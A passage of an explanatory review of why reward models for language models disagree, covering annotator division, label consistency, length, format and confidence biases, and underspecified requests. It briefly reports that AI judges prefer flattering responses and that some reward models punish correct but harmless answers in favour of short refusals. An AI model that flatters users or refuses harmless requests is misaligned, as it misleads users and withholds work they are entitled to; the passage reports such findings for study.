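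| Kind of pair | MultiPref, majority verdicts | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority verdicts | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators had strong preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, and slightly more decisive when annotators on both sides felt strongly. On HelpSteer2, margins were only three or four percentage points smaller for divided pairs. A two-two vote should have produced a probability of 50%. An AI judge that could choose a winner or declare a tie picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs annotators agreed on.

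The usual practice of training on majority verdicts doesn't explain this. Majority voting exaggerates margins, but the more divided pair still has the smaller one. With three annotators per pair, a response that 60% of people prefer wins the vote 65% of the time, and one that 90% prefer wins 97% of the time, so the ideal margins rise from 0.41 to 0.61 and from 2.20 to 3.55. The models trained on every label also had the same problem.

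Training on every label lowered the margins everywhere. The MultiPref model trained this way gave its preferred response an average probability of 64.7% across all test pairs, and it matched annotators' choices 64.8% of the time. So it had learned quite accurately how often people disagree, but not which pairs they disagree about. The model trained on majority verdicts was overconfident, with an average probability of 76.2% and an accuracy of 66.3%.

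The more recent *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found that reward models trained on vote shares produced smaller margins than ones trained on majority verdicts. The paper treats this as confirmation that a Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement by shrinking its margins. But the comparison would give the same result if margins shrank on all pairs, including those annotators agreed on, and on MultiPref they shrank more or less uniformly.

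### Detecting division from the margin

A developer might use small margins as a warning that people are divided. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen strongly divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

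The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 and 0.438 on MultiPref, and 0.482 and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. Models trained to reproduce the 1-to-5 ratings did no better, at 0.488 and 0.481. Two public reward models, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

All of these AUROCs are below 0.5, but only Nemotron's is clearly below chance. The MultiPref test set has 74 strongly divided pairs and 127 agreed ones, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. When a divided pair was compared with an agreed one, Nemotron's margin was larger on the divided pair about 60% of the time.

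Noise in the votes would push any detector towards 0.5, since some "divided" pairs merely happened to get a dissenting annotator. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because reward models that predict a spread of scores did better than chance on the same task. The text of a pair must therefore contain some sign that people will split over it, which the ordinary margin doesn't capture.

A likely reason is that the two responses in a divided pair are often very different. When annotators agreed on a tie, margins were smaller in every model, so reward models do seem able to detect when responses are similar in quality. But in a divided pair, such as the long and short answers to the necklace question, a reward model has to combine how much it rewards detail, how much it rewards brevity and everything else into one margin. That margin will be close to zero only if large effects in opposite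 directions cancel almost exactly, and a small error in weighing them leaves a large margin in one direction or the other.

### Large margins do not settle whether models conflict

These results show that the first step of the derivation doesn't describe real reward models, since their margins don't follow the vote share on individual pairs. The results are still consistent with the mathematics, which assumes enough data to learn each vote share and a model that can represent it. A real reward model trains on a few labels for each of several thousand pairs and then has to predict preferences for pairs it has never seen.

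The second step, from margins to conflicts, remains untested. Zhang and colleagues measured how decisive each model was, but not whether different models favoured the same response. Two models that are each 80% confident on divided pairs may both favour the longer response and never conflict, or they may weigh the competing considerations differently and conflict often.

In the second case, the conflicts would be more serious than the derivation implies. The derivation predicts that reward models will often disagree on evenly split pairs, but only with margins close to zero, which would have little effect on training. Two reward models that each score a different response much higher would push language models in opposite directions.

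The derivation also assumes that noise is the same for every pair. If reward models are less accurate at comparing responses that differ in many ways, their errors would be larger on divided pairs. These larger errors could raise the conflict rate even when average margins are large, and they can't be detected from a single model's margins.

Existing labels are enough to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues ran Skywork, Nemotron and their own two Bradley-Terry models on the same MultiPref test set, so someone could count how often any two of the models chose different responses when annotators were divided and when they agreed. The four models differ in base model and training data, so the count wouldn't isolate a cause, but it would show whether the models disagree more often when annotators do.

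### Three ways to get a 50/50 vote

A second problem with the simple prediction is that a vote share can mean several things. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which of these meanings preference data can distinguish. In its setup, each annotator has a stable type and, for a given pair, can prefer A, prefer B, or have no preference. Having no preference covers ties, abstentions and pairs the annotator finds impossible to compare. If the interface forces a choice, an annotator with no preference picks A or B at random with equal probability.

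Three numbers describe each pair. The average preference, μ, runs from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance between different people's average preferences. The third, α, is the share of responses that express no preference.

Forced votes determine only μ, because the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2 regardless of τ and α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any τ and α are compatible with the votes as long as α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². More votes don't help, because they would be equally likely under all these combinations.

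The extreme case is a 50/50 vote, where μ is 0. It could come from any of three populations:

| Population | Lasting disagreement (τ) | No preference (α) | Two people choose differently | One person chooses differently on repeating | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
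| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can identify the population with two fixed camps by asking the same people again, because its members repeat their choices. Repeated labels can't separate people whose preferences change from people who have none, so the developer also needs an abstain option to tell all three populations apart.

In the first of these checks, τ/2 equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. For example, if 70% of people vote for A on a pair, two random annotators will differ 42% of the time. If a typical annotator changes their choice 30% of the time when asked again, the gap is 12 percentage points and τ is 0.24.

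Estimating τ for a single pair takes far more labels than developers normally collect. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes per pair and up to 64 repeated ones in their simulations, whereas MultiPref has four votes per pair. But because τ is proportional to the gap, a researcher could average over many pairs of the same kind. A few hundred repeated labels on political prompts and a few hundred on prompts where responses differ only in length would give a rough estimate of lasting disagreement for each kind of prompt.

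The theorem assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their type is fixed. If people remember their first answer, they will look more consistent than they are, and the formula will overstate lasting disagreement. The simulations used only synthetic data. Lasting disagreement also need not be about values. Someone who always prefers short answers contributes to τ in the same way as someone with firm views on abortion.

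### Who does the labelling

Lasting differences between annotators can make reward models conflict in a way that momentary noise can't. Suppose that, from the 50/50 population with two fixed camps, one developer happens to recruit 70% of its annotators from the camp that prefers A, and another recruits only 30% from it. If both reward models learn their own annotators' vote shares, the margins are 0.85 and −0.85. With random errors of standard deviation 1, the models conflict 68% of the time, compared with 50% if both developers had drawn on the same 50/50 mix of people.

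If every annotator's preference changes from moment to moment, both developers will get a 50/50 vote whichever annotators they hire. Any disagreement between their reward models then comes from chance.

Developers hire different kinds of annotators. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares two groups in MultiPref, where two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each pair of responses. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, so any comparison of the groups' majority labels depends heavily on how ties are broken. Crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

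Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one group called a tie, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha also compared the authors and recruited experts who labeled MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark, and found similar rates of 30.5% for different labels and 8.5% for opposite winners, based on 246 cases.

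This is weaker evidence of a difference between crowdworkers and experts than it appears. Suppose both groups came from one population in which, for every pair, 82% of people prefer the same response. With two people in each group, the groups would choose opposite responses by chance in about 9% of the cases where both were unanimous. Showing that experts want something different would require a second group of crowdworkers as a control, but MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per pair.

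One result suggests that near-ties are not the whole explanation. If the groups disagreed mainly over responses of similar quality, they should disagree more often when the two language models that wrote the responses are closely matched. Across all pairs, Jha found that the groups' majority labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51.4% of pairs from the least closely matched. But the difference in quality between two models is only a rough guide to the difference between two responses, because a weaker model can still write the better answer.

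Crowdworkers' and experts' labels gave the same ranking of the six language models in MultiPref, because differences on individual pairs largely cancelled out when Jha averaged over thousands of them. The match was partly luck, and Jha estimates that switching annotator groups would change the order of a six-model ranking 28% of the time and of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

A reward model learns from labels one pair at a time, so Jha suspects that it would pick up differences that a ranking averages out. Jha did not train any reward models, but did test three AI judges on MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because paid crowdworkers supplied much of the preference data used to train the judges, but Jha had no information about that data to check this.

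### How often people repeat their choices

Estimating how much disagreement is lasting requires knowing how often people contradict themselves. The most direct evidence comes from a small follow-up in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper about whether people like responses that draw on an assistant's memories of them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

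With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", so in some of the changes, people may have lost a preference rather than reversed it.

Even so, the result gives a sense of scale. If people changed their choice 32% of the time on a pair with a 50/50 vote, where two strangers disagree 50% of the time, the gap would be 18 percentage points and τ would be 0.36. The same numbers would result if half the population chose A 80% of the time and the other half chose B 80% of the time. The real value of τ for evenly split pairs is probably lower, because the 32% is an average that includes easier pairs, and people are likely to change their choice more often on hard ones.

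*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of labelling, in which people identified techniques of social influence. They labelled some of the material both before and after the main task. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between different annotators was 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the second, while annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.442. If chance agreement was about the same in both calculations, disagreement within one person was roughly four-fifths as large as disagreement between two. Some of the change over time may have been learning, though, since annotators had gained practice in between. Experts were more consistent with themselves than non-experts, at 0.514 against 0.394.

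Some split votes seem to come from indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses they were comparing and found that those who went back and forth between the two at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators. Rereading in general was associated with less disagreement, so slow reading alone doesn't explain the finding.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect a preference. They looked for cases where someone had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated on a 100-point scale, scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 35.7%. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", a friendly greeting with an offer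 of help.

They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person's scores for the same response differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

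Ghafouri and colleagues classified all inconsistent ratings of generic content as non-attitudes, and most inconsistent ratings of value-laden content as constructed preferences. But they used the content to tell the two categories apart, so this pattern follows largely from their definitions. Ratings are also a stricter test of consistency than choices between responses, because someone can lower both scores by 20 points without changing which response they prefer.

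In PluriHarms, people who rated prompts inconsistently also rated them as less harmful, by an average of 13 points. This would matter for reward models if it holds up. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this to mean that unstable answers bias the data rather than just adding noise. Alternatively, people who give nearly everything a very high harm rating may look consistent because they have little room to vary. Removing inconsistent annotators would then favour people with strict views, and a reward model trained on the remaining labels would learn those views.

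No one yet knows whether filtering of this kind improves reward models, and few datasets could be used to test it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed research on language processing in *Consistency is Key* and found that researchers rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves over time.

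## Length, format and other matters of style

Style is the most common reason people disagree about responses to ordinary assistant requests. But reward models can share a style bias, so style makes them disagree only where their biases differ.

Two reward models can disagree because of length even if both favour longer answers. Suppose both rate the content of a short answer 2 points above that of a long one, but one model adds 1 point for length and the other adds 3. The first then scores the short answer 1 point higher overall, and the second scores the long answer 1 point higher. If the long answer had better content, both models would score it higher, so models that reward length by different amounts conflict only when the shorter response has the better content. If one model rewards length and another penalises it, they can conflict whichever response is better, as long as the responses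 are close in content quality.

### The discrepancy competition

To find conflicts directly, Luo and colleagues ran a competition that selected, for every two reward models, the ten response pairs on which the models' rescaled margins differed most. They chose each set of ten from 10,000 possible pairs, so the 450 pairs selected in total come from the most extreme 0.1% of differences between any two models.

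The AI judge agreed most often with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (91.6%) and least often with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (24.9%). The average across the ten models is 49.9%. When two models rank a pair in opposite orders, the judge must agree with exactly one of them. We would therefore expect an average near 50% if nearly all the selected pairs were such reversals, though the selection rule doesn't guarantee that they were.

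*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model ranked last led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three of the four lowest-ranked models came from the same Skywork-V2 series, whose developer curated the training data to avoid a preference for long responses.

Luo and colleagues publish five of the conflicts, and the judge disagreed with a Skywork-V2 model in all five. The table shows each model's margin in favour of the response the judge chose, on the rescaled range from 0 to 1.

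| Prompt | Model that agreed with the judge | Margin | Model that disagreed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.15 | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.59 |
| A funny, inspiring poem for Women's Day | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 |
| The best ending to some advice about aggressive cats | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.07 | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.53 |
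| How AI could improve healthcare | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.29 | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.54 |
| The wavelengths of light that hot metals emit | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.67 | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 |

In the cat and healthcare cases, the printed labels contradict the printed scores about which model preferred which response. The table follows the scores.

Luo and colleagues see a bias towards short answers in the lemming, healthcare and metals cases. Both lemming answers explain that mass suicide is a myth and mention the 1958 Disney film that spread it, and the Skywork-V2 model strongly favoured the shorter one. But the longer answer opens by calling the prompt "a fantastic question", and the judge's choice in the metals case begins with a similar compliment, so the Skywork-V2 models may have penalised the flattery rather than the length. The cat case doesn't fit a preference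 for brevity, since the Skywork-V2 model preferred the fuller answer and the judge chose the one Luo and colleagues describe as more concise.

The disagreement in the metals case is partly about technical level. Both answers explain black-body radiation, but one goes straight to Planck's law while the other starts with a short plain answer and includes a table of colours. Most of the gap between the reward models comes from ArmoRM, which scored the more accessible answer 0.67 higher. Skywork-V2 scored the formal one only 0.10 higher.

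The poems are of similar length, and neither can be factually wrong. The judge chose a loose, modern poem that mentions Beyoncé and Malala, and the Skywork-V2 model chose one in rhyming couplets. Both reward models in this case start from Llama 3.1 8B, so their difference in preference must come from later training.

The judge's instructions were to return only the number of the better response, so the reasons printed beside the cases, such as one poem's emotional impact, are interpretations by Luo and colleagues.

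### Limits of the competition

The prompts were harder versions of items from six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, common sense, truthfulness and general instructions. Few of them would bring moral or political views into conflict, so the lack of such conflicts among the five cases is not evidence that reward models agree about values.

The rescaling is also sensitive to extreme scores. If a model's scores run from −5 to 5, a margin of 2 becomes 0.2. If one odd response scores 45, the range grows to 50 and the same margin shrinks to 0.04. A model with such an outlier will rarely have the large margins that get a pair selected, so the selected pairs will mostly be ones where its opponent's margin was unusually large. Unusually large margins are more likely than average to be overestimates, just as the highest of 64 noisy scores is. In four of the five published cases, the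 Skywork-V2 model had the larger margin, so this effect may account for some of the series' poor results.

The judge had to pick a winner even when two responses were equally good, and its instructions asked for both conciseness and depth. Its choices still seem fairly reproducible. On a sample of 200 selected pairs, it agreed with two other AI judges 95% and 96% of the time, and with the majority of three language-processing researchers 94.5% of the time. However, AI judges can share a bias, and three researchers are a narrow sample of people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) found that AI judges, including an earlier Claude model, preferred the more flattering version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This is a concern here because the winning response in two of the five cases opens with a compliment.

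### Changing the style of the same answer

Controlled tests vary the style of a response while holding its content roughly fixed. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a good response and a flawed one. Every response comes in three versions: a short summary, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type. Pairing each good version with each flawed version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good response has the richer style in three "easy" comparisons, and the flawed response does in three "hard" ones.

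A model that ignored style would be equally accurate on both. Of the 20 top-ranked models, 19 did better on the easy comparisons, by between 22 and 56 percentage points. These are some of them:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 34.5% | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 53.0% | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
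| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

SOLAR, the exception, is a chat model that scores each response by the probability it assigns to it. Such scores can favour short responses, because every extra word lowers the total probability.

So nearly all these models are biased in the same direction, but by different amounts. Their accuracies also set bounds on how often two models disagree. BTRM and Nemotron must disagree on between 10% and 28% of the easy comparisons, and on between 22% and 91% of the hard ones. This fits the earlier example, in which two models that reward length by different amounts conflict only when the shorter response is better.

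Later models have a smaller bias on this test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a difference of 21.8 points for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 35.5 for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The larger model is right on 70.1% of hard comparisons, compared with 46.6% for the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Yet in the competition, the judge agreed with the newer model less often than with the older one (37.6% against 44.1%), so the competition must measure more than resistance to rich formatting.

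### Where the size of the bias comes from

The random seed seems to matter little. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained five reward models from Google's Gemma 2 9B, each with a different seed. Accuracy on the hard comparisons averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The models may still have disagreed on individual comparisons, but they had almost the same overall bias.

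The preference data matter much more. In open preference datasets, the chosen response is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected the bias, gave the pairs new weights (reversing the label on about 5% of them), and trained again with the same base model and responses. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%.

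The change varied widely by topic. On chat prompts, hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, so the original and reweighted models must disagree on at least 36% of those comparisons. On code, it rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

Reweighting also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy comparisons for prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In these comparisons, the good response answers the question and the flawed one refuses. Accuracy fell because refusals tend to be short and the new weights made the model favour length less. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Two reward models that differ only in how they treat length can therefore appear to disagree about safety.

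### Format leaves less room for conflict than length

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness separately. GPT-4o rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so both carried any side effects of rewriting. Each feature had 100 pairs, with three human judgements per pair.

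Four reward models trained on the same Skywork dataset preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time on average, about as often as people did. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues give only averages over the four models, but an average still limits how often the models can disagree. If the four models choose the structured version 89.5% of the time on average, disagreement is highest when one model dissents on 42% of the response pairs and none dissents on the rest. One dissenter among four puts half of the possible pairings of models in conflict, so the average rate of disagreement between two models can't exceed 21%. The same calculation for length gives a limit of about 60%. The models must therefore largely agree about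 structure, but they could disagree about length often or hardly at all.

The training labels may explain this. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that learned only this preference would score the response with the list 0.64 higher and choose it every time, so a moderate preference among annotators can become a nearly unanimous one among models. Annotators chose the response with more jargon 54.4% of the time, which gives a margin of only 0.18. A slightly different group of annotators could reverse that preference and therefore the choices of any model trained on their labels.

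### Newer models can penalise length

The clearest evidence of biases in opposite directions comes from Fein and colleagues, who tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one.

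| Model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, a much older model, couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and when the lengths differed it usually chose the more verbose one. The four newer models were less likely to choose a correct answer when it was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting for the earlier bias toward long answers.

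These results seem to conflict with RM-Bench, where the Skywork-V2 models still favour the richer style. The difference is probably due to how the two tests vary length. The short responses in RM-Bench are summaries that leave out information, whereas Fein and colleagues padded a solution that was already complete. A reward model can favour detail and also penalise padding, so two models may disagree about length on mathematics and agree about it elsewhere.

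Other tests also found that reward models differ in how much they favour length. When Fein and colleagues had the models score 64 responses to the same general prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.17 for DeBERTa, 0.13 for Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. All the models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) preferred the longer option on a test of utilitarian judgements, but the effect was twice as strong in some as in others. If two options differed only in that one was ten tokens longer, the model with the weakest effect would prefer the longer one 67% of the time, and the model with the strongest effect would prefer it 80% of the time.

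On RewardBench 2, scores rose with response length for all five of Fein and colleagues' models, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared bias than they appear. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark's usual format as one chosen response and three rejected ones from several language models, so longer responses may score higher because they are better. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, and scores for different prompts can differ by arbitrary constants.

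### Shared and opposing biases

Reward models mostly prefer structured and confident answers, but some favor longer answers and others shorter ones, to varying degrees. The preference for confidence is particularly consistent. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the accuracy of all five models fell, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

Even for this bias, overall results can hide conflicts between models on particular kinds of question. Given the same wrong answer with and without the hedge, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version on only 5.6% of mathematics questions, and the smallest Skywork-V2 model on 1.8%, so they could disagree on at most 7.4%. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, they preferred the hedged version on 62.6% and 6.0% respectively, so they must have disagreed on at least 56.6%.

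Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how likely it was to produce a response compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. DeBERTa also gave higher scores to text typical of Llama-2-7B (a correlation of 0.16), but Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave it lower scores (−0.21). The effects are modest, and some may reflect differences in quality, since the test did not hold the content fixed.

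Researchers could measure disagreements over style more directly with the test set introduced in *BiasReducer* (2026), which contains real comparisons where people preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted response. Models that reward length by different amounts should disagree most on these pairs, and counting the pairs that two models rank in opposite order would show how much disagreement their different biases cause.

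## Requests that leave out what the user wants

Some style preferences are guesses about a detail the user left out. A short explanation of photosynthesis suits someone checking a fact and a long one suits someone writing an essay, but "Explain photosynthesis" could come from either. A reward model still has to score both answers, and two models can disagree because their training data favoured different guesses. If that is the cause, the disagreement should disappear once the user supplies the missing detail.

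Requests that leave out what the user wants are common. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some queries in more than one class. Only 2% were ambiguous because a word had two meanings, as in "What is a transformer?" Usually the words are clear, but the user hasn't said who they are or what they need the answer for.

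### How a missing detail becomes a conflict

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat the score of a response to an incomplete request as an average over the possible readings, weighted by how likely each one is. The margin between two responses averages in the same way:

margin = Σ (weight on reading z) × (margin under reading z)

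For the request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, response A is the in-character description and response B is the command prompt. Two reward models could both score A 2 points higher if the user wants role play and B 3 points higher if the user wants a simulated terminal, and differ only in the weight they give each reading.

| | Weight on role play | Weight on terminal | Margin in favour of A |
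|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0 |

Model 1 prefers A and model 2 prefers B, although they would agree on either complete version of the request. They disagree whenever one puts more than 60% of the weight on role play and the other puts less. That could happen if the first model's annotators were mostly casual users and the second's were mostly programmers. The numbers are invented, and an ordinary reward model doesn't calculate such weights explicitly or learn exactly this average. The example still shows how little two models need to differ to prefer different responses.

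Pitis and colleagues use the formula to put a limit on a reward model's error. The same algebra limits the difference between two reward models' margins, which can't exceed the sum of

- the average difference between their margins under each reading, and
- the difference in weight on each reading, multiplied by the size of the margin under it and added up.

In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.5, which is the whole gap between 0.5 and −1.0. Stating the intended reading in the request removes the second part. If the models still conflict, they disagree about the complete request.

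Reward models seem to have default readings of requests that leave out what the user wants. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the same preference pairs from the perspective of each of five imaginary users. A reward model given no description of the user matched 78% of the choices made for one user and only 31% for another.

But two models conflict only if their defaults differ, and sometimes the defaults are the same. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how two reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, scored answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament has several champions, any of whom is a correct answer. Both models scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, above four doubles champions. They put nine of the ten pairs among these five players in the same order, and ArmoRM's scores for the tenth pair differed by only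 0.001. Both also scored Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, below Jack Sock, who didn't win a title there that year.

On a larger set of prompts with several correct answers, Viswanathan and colleagues found that four reward models gave two correct answers nearly equal scores only 35% to 45% of the time. Reward models therefore usually score one answer noticeably higher than another that is equally good, but nobody has counted how often different models give the higher score to the same answer.

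### What similar accuracy hides

*Beyond the Binary*, an early test of open-ended prompts, compared one reward model's predictions with human estimates on 150 response pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on 44 prompts with a single correct answer and at 0.57 on 106 prompts with several. Some of this gap comes from unfamiliar data, since the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69 on the four datasets the model had trained on. This smaller difference could be due to chance, given the small samples.

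*Beyond the Binary* also lists pairs of paraphrases as a weakness of reward models, but its results don't support this. The correlation was 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.64 for other pairs.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison between models. It tests seven reward models on DailyBench, a set of subjective everyday requests from LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The models' accuracies ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on DailyBench. Two models that were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 were 0.2 points apart on DailyBench.

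Models with similar accuracies can still disagree often. Two models with accuracies of 60.0% and 68.7% can disagree on anywhere from 9% to 71% of pairs.

The models' similar accuracies may even hide a real difference between them, because each label is a single user's vote. Jia and colleagues suggest that people split about 70 to 30 on subjective requests. If every pair split that way, a model that always picked the more popular response would match only 70% of votes. A model that matched 60% of votes would pick the more popular response 75% of the time, and one that matched 68.7% would pick it 97% of the time. The best and worst of the seven models would then disagree on at least 22% of pairs, although their accuracies are less than 9 points apart.

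The ceiling would also be 70% if people were evenly split on half the pairs and split 90 to 10 on the rest. On an evenly split pair, either choice matches half the votes, so accuracy doesn't show whether the models agree there. The bunching of accuracy scores does show that a model's advantage on questions of correctness mostly disappears when predicting a stranger's taste.

### Asking, guessing or covering every reading

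A response can avoid guessing by asking the user a question or by answering several readings of the request at once. Zhang and colleagues tested which of these an AI judge prefers, using underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a collection of requests that an assistant shouldn't simply carry out. On average, the judge scored responses that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions 6.94. They also found six underspecified prompts in WildBench, a benchmark also scored by an AI judge, where one language model had asked for clarification. The clarifying response lost in five of them.

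Six cases is a very small sample, and the 8.48 and 6.94 come from different responses, which may also have differed in quality. Both results also concern AI judges. If reward models share the judges' preference for answers that address several readings of a request, that preference won't make them disagree.

Developers who write the reward by hand disagree about whether a model should ask for missing details or answer without them. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives a language model −2.0 for answering while details are still missing, and 1.0 for a question that covers all of them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) rewards a response to an ambiguous question according to how many of the valid answers it includes. A clarifying question includes none, so this rule would rank it below an answer that covers several interpretations, while the first rule would rank it above.

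*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses separate, adjustable penalties to determine when the language model should ask a clarifying question. The right penalty depends on how much a question would annoy the user, which most requests also leave out.

When a request is ambiguous, language models mostly guess what the user wants. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they often recognise the ambiguity but answer as if the question were complete, and links this to the reward signals used in training.

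### Supplying the missing detail

Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models can use a detail that the prompt leaves out. They had GPT-4 Turbo construct pairs of responses in which that detail determines which is better. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response emphasises nutrition and history, the other emphasises the pizza industry, and a one-sentence criterion determines which is better. They also tested real pairs from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), using GPT-4 to guess what the users wanted because this had not been recorded.

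The table gives the accuracy of two reward models, UltraRM and one built on Mistral 7B, and the highest disagreement rate possible at those accuracies.

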